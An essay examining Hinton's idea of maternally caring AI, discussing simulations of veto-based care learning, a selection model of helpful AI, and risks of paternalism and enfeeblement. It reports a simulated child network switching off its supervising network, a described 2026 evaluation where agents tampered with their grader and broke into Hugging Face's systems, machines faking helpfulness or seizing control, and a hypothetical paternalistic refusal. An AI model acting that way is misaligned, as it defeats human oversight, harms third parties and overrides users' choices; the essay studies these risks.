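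A body might still matter if care requires feeling. According to Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, the philosopher Paul Thagard has called maternal AI implausible. The article agrees but argues that the biochemistry of emotion is not the only problem, because a machine's simulated emotions are also strategic. This second objection is more useful. A con artist has the right biochemistry and can still fake affection for an elderly widow to get her money. Her safety depends on whether his kindness would continue if he had nothing to gain, and we can ask the same about a machine without first deciding whether it feels anything.

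### Why someone has to supply the care

A machine can have every signal of a person's need and still learn nothing about caring for her. Balogh proves this with a thought experiment about two physically identical worlds that give a learner the same rewards but differ in what counts as harm to another person. If neither the learner's goal nor its inputs depend on that difference, it learns from the same information in both worlds and ends up behaving the same way. In a simulation, Balogh reversed every label of harm, and the learner's behaviour developed identically at every step.

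The theorem is almost obvious once stated, and its proof takes one line. It leaves open whether care can arise from richer training and whether a language model's knowledge of human kindness has any effect. A learner could also learn to help if grateful people reward it for helping. But the theorem does clarify what natural selection did for mammals. Selection gave mothers brains to which a pup's condition matters. A machine has no equivalent unless its designers, training or circumstances make people's welfare affect what it learns.

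Balogh thinks a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. In his simulated world, a "mother" network brings up a "child" network among a few people who get thirsty. At each step, there is a 0.5 probability of a request for water, which the child has two steps to meet. The child can bring water, replace water that someone has poisoned, or do its own work for a reward. Each drink of clean water earns it 3 points of thanks. If the child proposes something harmful, the mother stops it and takes the right action instead.

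The child has a fixed list of harms and learns to score each action by the worst harm it could not avoid afterward. An action scores 1 if all harm can still be avoided, 0.2 if a request will go unmet, and 0 if someone will drink poison. The child may choose only from actions that score at least 0.5 or, if none do, from those with the highest score. Among these, it takes the one that brings it the most reward.

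Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps are left. If the child spends one step on its own work, nobody is harmed yet, but on the last step it can only serve poisoned water or let the request lapse. Working therefore scores 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1, because the child can then serve clean water on the last step, so replacing it is the only action allowed.

Balogh uses a veto because a fixed penalty for harm can be too small. If the child gains 3 points for thanks and loses 100 for neglecting a request, neglect scores higher once the child's own work is worth more than 103. A larger penalty only raises that threshold. A penalty works if the designer knows the largest reward the child could ever gain and sets the penalty high enough, but that maximum is hard to know for a machine whose abilities are growing. The same problem affects a design that gives a partner's need a fixed weight,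 however large.

This differs from mammalian care. In a mouse, hunger and care compete and either can win, but Balogh's child cannot trade a person's safety for its own reward, however large. The design also needs no hunger or other internal state to regulate, so if it works, machines can protect people without following the path from self-care to care for others that Churchland describes for mammals.

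The approach works within its small world. In one test, the child learned with two people, and Balogh removed the mother once the child's scores were accurate enough. The child then entered a world with four people, and the reward for its own work rose from 2 to 60. In all five runs, the rate of harm stayed at the unavoidable minimum of 0.0118 per step. In a related test, a child that had not learned to score harm left requests unmet at a rate of 0.354 per step. The scores depend on a person's situation, not their name, so they also transferred to a world of 128 people without further training.

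The guarantee covers only the kinds of situation that Balogh described in advance. Suppose two people are thirsty at once, with two steps left. A child that has only dealt with single requests would judge it safe to work for one step, but that leaves time to serve only one person. Balogh found that the old scores allowed harmful actions in this situation. The design also needs a correct model of what each action leads to and a complete list of harms. A machine that deals with ordinary people has neither, and it would also have to recognise their needs from speech and behaviour.

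### Whether the care would last

Hinton's first answer about self-rewriting machines is somewhat persuasive if a machine judges changes to its code by its current values, like the father who refuses the pill. But it covers only deliberate changes whose effects the machine foresees. A machine could also lose its concern by accident while learning something else.

In one of Balogh's experiments, the child was learning when to say a harmless word and when to avoid a harmful one. Balogh then trained it on another task designed to make the two words look alike to the network. Without protection, its judgements deteriorated in all three runs. In one, it came to allow harmful speech. In the other two, it sometimes forbade every action, so it could not help anyone.

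Protected networks avoided both failures. Before accepting each change, the child checked whether it could still make all the required judgements by a safe margin. If it could not, it tried a smaller change or rejected the change. In one run it rejected 72 of 120 proposed changes completely, yet it still improved at the other task. Across 486 test episodes, networks using the two protection methods Balogh tried caused no avoidable harm.

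This is a useful answer to accidental loss, but it does not resolve the doubt Hinton raised in October 2026. Balogh assumes that the child cannot alter the check or the veto, but a machine able to rewrite all its code could alter both. He has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep them.

In another of his experiments, the child could switch off the mother during its upbringing. It often did so once its own work earned 6 points, because she was interrupting that work. The reward for helping would have had to be at least about 82% of the reward for working to prevent this. The child's care for thirsty people did not extend to the mother supervising it. Designers would need to protect human oversight separately, even in a machine that cared about people's other needs.

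### When dependence on people favours care

Machines still depend on people for electricity, computers and repairs, which may give them a reason to be helpful. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that this dependence would lead machines to treat people kindly. Lo and Zhao test his idea with a mathematical model in which AI systems multiply as people deploy more copies of them. Some copies spend part of their resources helping people. The others spend all their resources on multiplying, so their numbers grow faster in normal times.

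Helpful AI systems gain no advantage over other systems from general benefits to humanity. If helpful AI makes people richer and they buy more computers, systems that helped nobody can use those computers too. A family of systems gains from helping only if people reward that family in particular. Lo and Zhao's main example is recovery from failure. Copies that share code and computers can fail together, and people may choose to restore the ones that have served them well, so helping can protect a family from being lost permanently.

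An example with invented numbers shows how this can favour a mixture of behaviours. In nine generations out of ten, each helper leaves 1.5 copies and each non-helper leaves 2. In the tenth, everything fails, and people restore all the helpers, which leave 1 copy each, and none of the others. If a fraction *f* of the family helps, its average growth rate per generation is

*0.9 ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 ln(f)*

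A family of copies with no helpers grows fastest at first but dies out at the first failure. Long-run growth is highest when 40% of the copies help. If people also restore 20% of the non-helpers by mistake, the best share of helpers falls to about 18%. Once they restore more than about 31% of the non-helpers, the best share is zero.

Machines that can repair themselves have the same effect, because copies that helped nobody still recover. AI systems' dependence on people can also weaken without new technology. If the systems can keep growing on their own and multiply faster than the supply of human help, each receives less help and has less reason to earn it. People may also stop rewarding the helpful systems. Checking which machines are helpful takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits, so each person does better by leaving the checking to others.

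In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can maintain a share of helpful AI that is too small to stop the human population from declining. Even then, people have some protection if the machines depend on them entirely, because the machines work less well, and so do less damage, as the people who repair them disappear. Punishing unhelpful machines does not deter them if the penalties are weak, and very strong penalties can make it more advantageous to fake helpfulness or evade control.

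These conclusions come from a model's assumptions, not from observations of AI populations. A few companies decide which systems to copy, and unlike natural selection, they can plan ahead. Still, the model exposes a weakness in Hinton's suggestion that most machines with maternal instincts would keep them. If a minority drop these instincts and multiply faster as a result, they will eventually become the majority unless something prevents it.

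The model also describes a different relationship from the one Hinton has in mind. A mother cares for a baby that cannot repair her. Machines that help people in order to be repaired are more like the baboons that defend each other in fights. Hinton wants care that would continue when people have nothing left to offer. Making machines depend on people cannot provide that, but it may give developers time to work on it.

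### Who would count as the machine's own

A maternal machine might favour some over others, as mammals do. Hinton wants such a machine to care for people as a mother cares for her baby, but if its care depended on kinship and familiarity, it would put its own copies first, because they share its code and may work alongside it all day.

Copies of AI systems have already acted together against people's interests. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which many of about 1,200 agents tried to understand, fool or tamper with the system grading them. About 700 helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A common task can explain their cooperation, so it is not evidence that they cared about one another. But if designers gave machines something like attachment to familiar companions, the machines might protect one another even without a common task.

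Balogh's design avoids some of this favouritism. An action is acceptable only if it is acceptable for every person it affects, so the child may not poison one person's water to help another. Concern for other machines could enter only through the child's own rewards, which can never override the veto. A designer could therefore keep the useful part of parental care, its responsiveness to need, without the bond to particular individuals. The machine might then treat people more fairly than a mother would, but with less devotion.

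### Protection against a person's wishes

A machine could put people first and still take away their freedom. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that Hinton thinks even a "very benevolent" superintelligent AI would often take control, because that is how to get things done. Hinton said it would push people aside only when its mission required it, which may not reassure people whose decisions it has taken over.

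*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) explains the writer Brian Christian's argument that good carers often act against someone's immediate preferences for the sake of that person's wider good. A father does this when he pulls his daughter back from a busy road. She is too young to understand the danger, and she will probably be glad later that he stopped her. But if she takes up mountaineering at 30 and he hides her passport, he can no longer defend himself in this way, even if he is right about the risk.

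The more he cared about her safety, the more likely he would be to hide it. The same would be true of a machine that gave great weight to people's survival and none to their choices. Hinton's requirement that the machine care more about people than about itself would not help, because a machine willing to sacrifice itself to keep someone safe could still lock her in the house. Yoshida and Man's agents could not face this problem, since their partners had needs but no wishes that conflicted with those needs.

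Rousse says that ethical care must also respect constraints such as autonomy, accountability and freedom from domination. These need to limit what the machine does for a person's good. If they only counted as part of that good, a large enough gain in safety could outweigh them. The machine could warn the mountaineer about the weather and leave the decision to her. It could have more authority to intervene if she were unconscious, or if her plan endangered someone else. The biology of parental care does not provide these distinctions, because a newborn has no considered plans for its mother to respect.

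### Care that leaves people passive

A machine that does everything people ask might still harm them by doing too much. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this danger enfeeblement. People who leave their work to machines may gradually lose the knowledge to run their own civilisation. Christian suggests that powerful AI could cause this by spoiling people, as an overindulgent parent spoils a child.

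Rousse thinks people would lose more than knowledge and skill. On his view, they learn what matters to them by noticing it, finding words for it, committing themselves without knowing how things will turn out, and working on it with others. A machine that removes every difficulty leaves them no occasion to practise these abilities. For example, if a man has an AI write to his sister after a quarrel, the letter may be better than one he could have written, but he may not discover what he is sorry for, and she may not learn it from him.

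Rousse presents an argument but does not measure what AI does to its users. Someone who hands her tax return to an AI may also have more time for her sister. The effect probably depends on which tasks people give up and what they do instead. Rousse proposes asking whether a system supports or replaces a person's own efforts to work out what matters, which is a better test than counting the tasks it performs.

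The psychologist Alison Gopnik, whose work Rousse and Christian both draw on, holds that good care supports a child's growing ability to act for itself. Many mammals, including marmosets, withdraw their help as their young develop. Hinton compares people to babies, but his comparison has no equivalent of growing up.

Machines may also lack one of the pressures that end parental care. A mammal mother has reason to wean her young, because making milk takes energy she could use to survive and raise another litter. A machine with ample power and no other young might never have a reason of its own to stop helping. Its designers would have to make people's independence part of what it cares about.

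That aim can conflict with respect for people's wishes. If the man asks for a letter to his sister and the machine refuses because writing it himself would be good for him, it is treating him as a child, even though the refusal is meant to keep him from becoming as dependent as one. It would do better to ask what he wants to say, then write the letter if he still wants it to.
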